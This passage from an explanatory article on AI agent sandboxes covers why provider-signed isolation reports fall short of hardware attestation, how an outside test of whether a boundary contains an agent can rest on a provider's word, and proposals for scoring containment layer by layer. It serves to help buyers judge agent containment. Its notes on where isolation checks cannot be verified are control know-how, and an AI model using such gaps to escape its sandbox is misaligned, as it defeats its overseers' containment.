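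Ghosh's comparison with other products gives E2B no credit for keeping keys out of the sandbox, but E2B now offers a feature that does this.

### Why the provider's signature isn't enough

A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. If a provider runs a customer's code in a container and signs a report that reads "vm", the signature will still be valid.

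Hardware attestation is stronger because the chip's maker vouches for the key and the provider doesn't control it. A provider would have to break the chip's security to lie about the measurement. Tracekit Box doesn't offer this protection if the provider runs it, because Ghosh treats the host and its operator as trusted. It protects the record from the agent, but an operator who controls the signer could write a false record.

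Outside checks can also rely on the provider's guarantee instead of testing the isolation. LatticeFlow AI's *Execution Sandbox (Claude Managed Agent)* describes an automated test of whether a boundary outside the sandbox contains an agent that has full rights inside it. For sandboxes that Anthropic runs, the test relies on Anthropic's guarantee. For self-hosted ones, it returns an error because the isolation can't be verified from outside. A customer who sees only the two results might conclude that Anthropic's sandboxes passed a test that self-hosted ones failed, although nobody had attacked either.

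Signed reports from a provider are still useful. A provider that has signed "vm" for every run in March can't claim in a dispute that it promised only containers. The customer should save each report as it arrives, since a provider that holds both the signing key and the only copy could replace it. One improvement Ghosh suggests is to have an outside witness sign the reports too, which would make this harder.

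### Proposals for a common rating

Most buyers won't check measurements or signed records, and some people would like to give them a score instead. In *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece of 7 October, Rob Whiteley (2026) argues that the real problem is that buyers can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one, and he discusses scoring containment. Whiteley is the chief executive of Coder (SiliconANGLE, 2025), which sells "self-hosted development environments" for programmers and their agents. His complaint could still be right, but any formula needs a careful look because a score that rewarded customers for running their own machines would help Coder.

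Version 1.0 of georgebuilds' *agent sandbox taxonomy* scores 18 products layer by layer, including E2B, Daytona, Modal and Sprites. Anyone can propose a correction, but the community has not yet reviewed the scores.

Scoring each layer separately is wise, because a single total can hide the failure that matters. A sandbox that scores 9 out of 10 for its engine and 1 for its network limits has the same average as one that scores 5 for both. The first would be a poor choice for handling a confidential customer list, while the second might be a poor choice for running a stranger's code, which could include a kernel exploit.

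Many products include several kinds of sandbox, so a useful rating would also include the kind tested, its settings and the test date. It would
 also distinguish what the tester measured from what the provider said.
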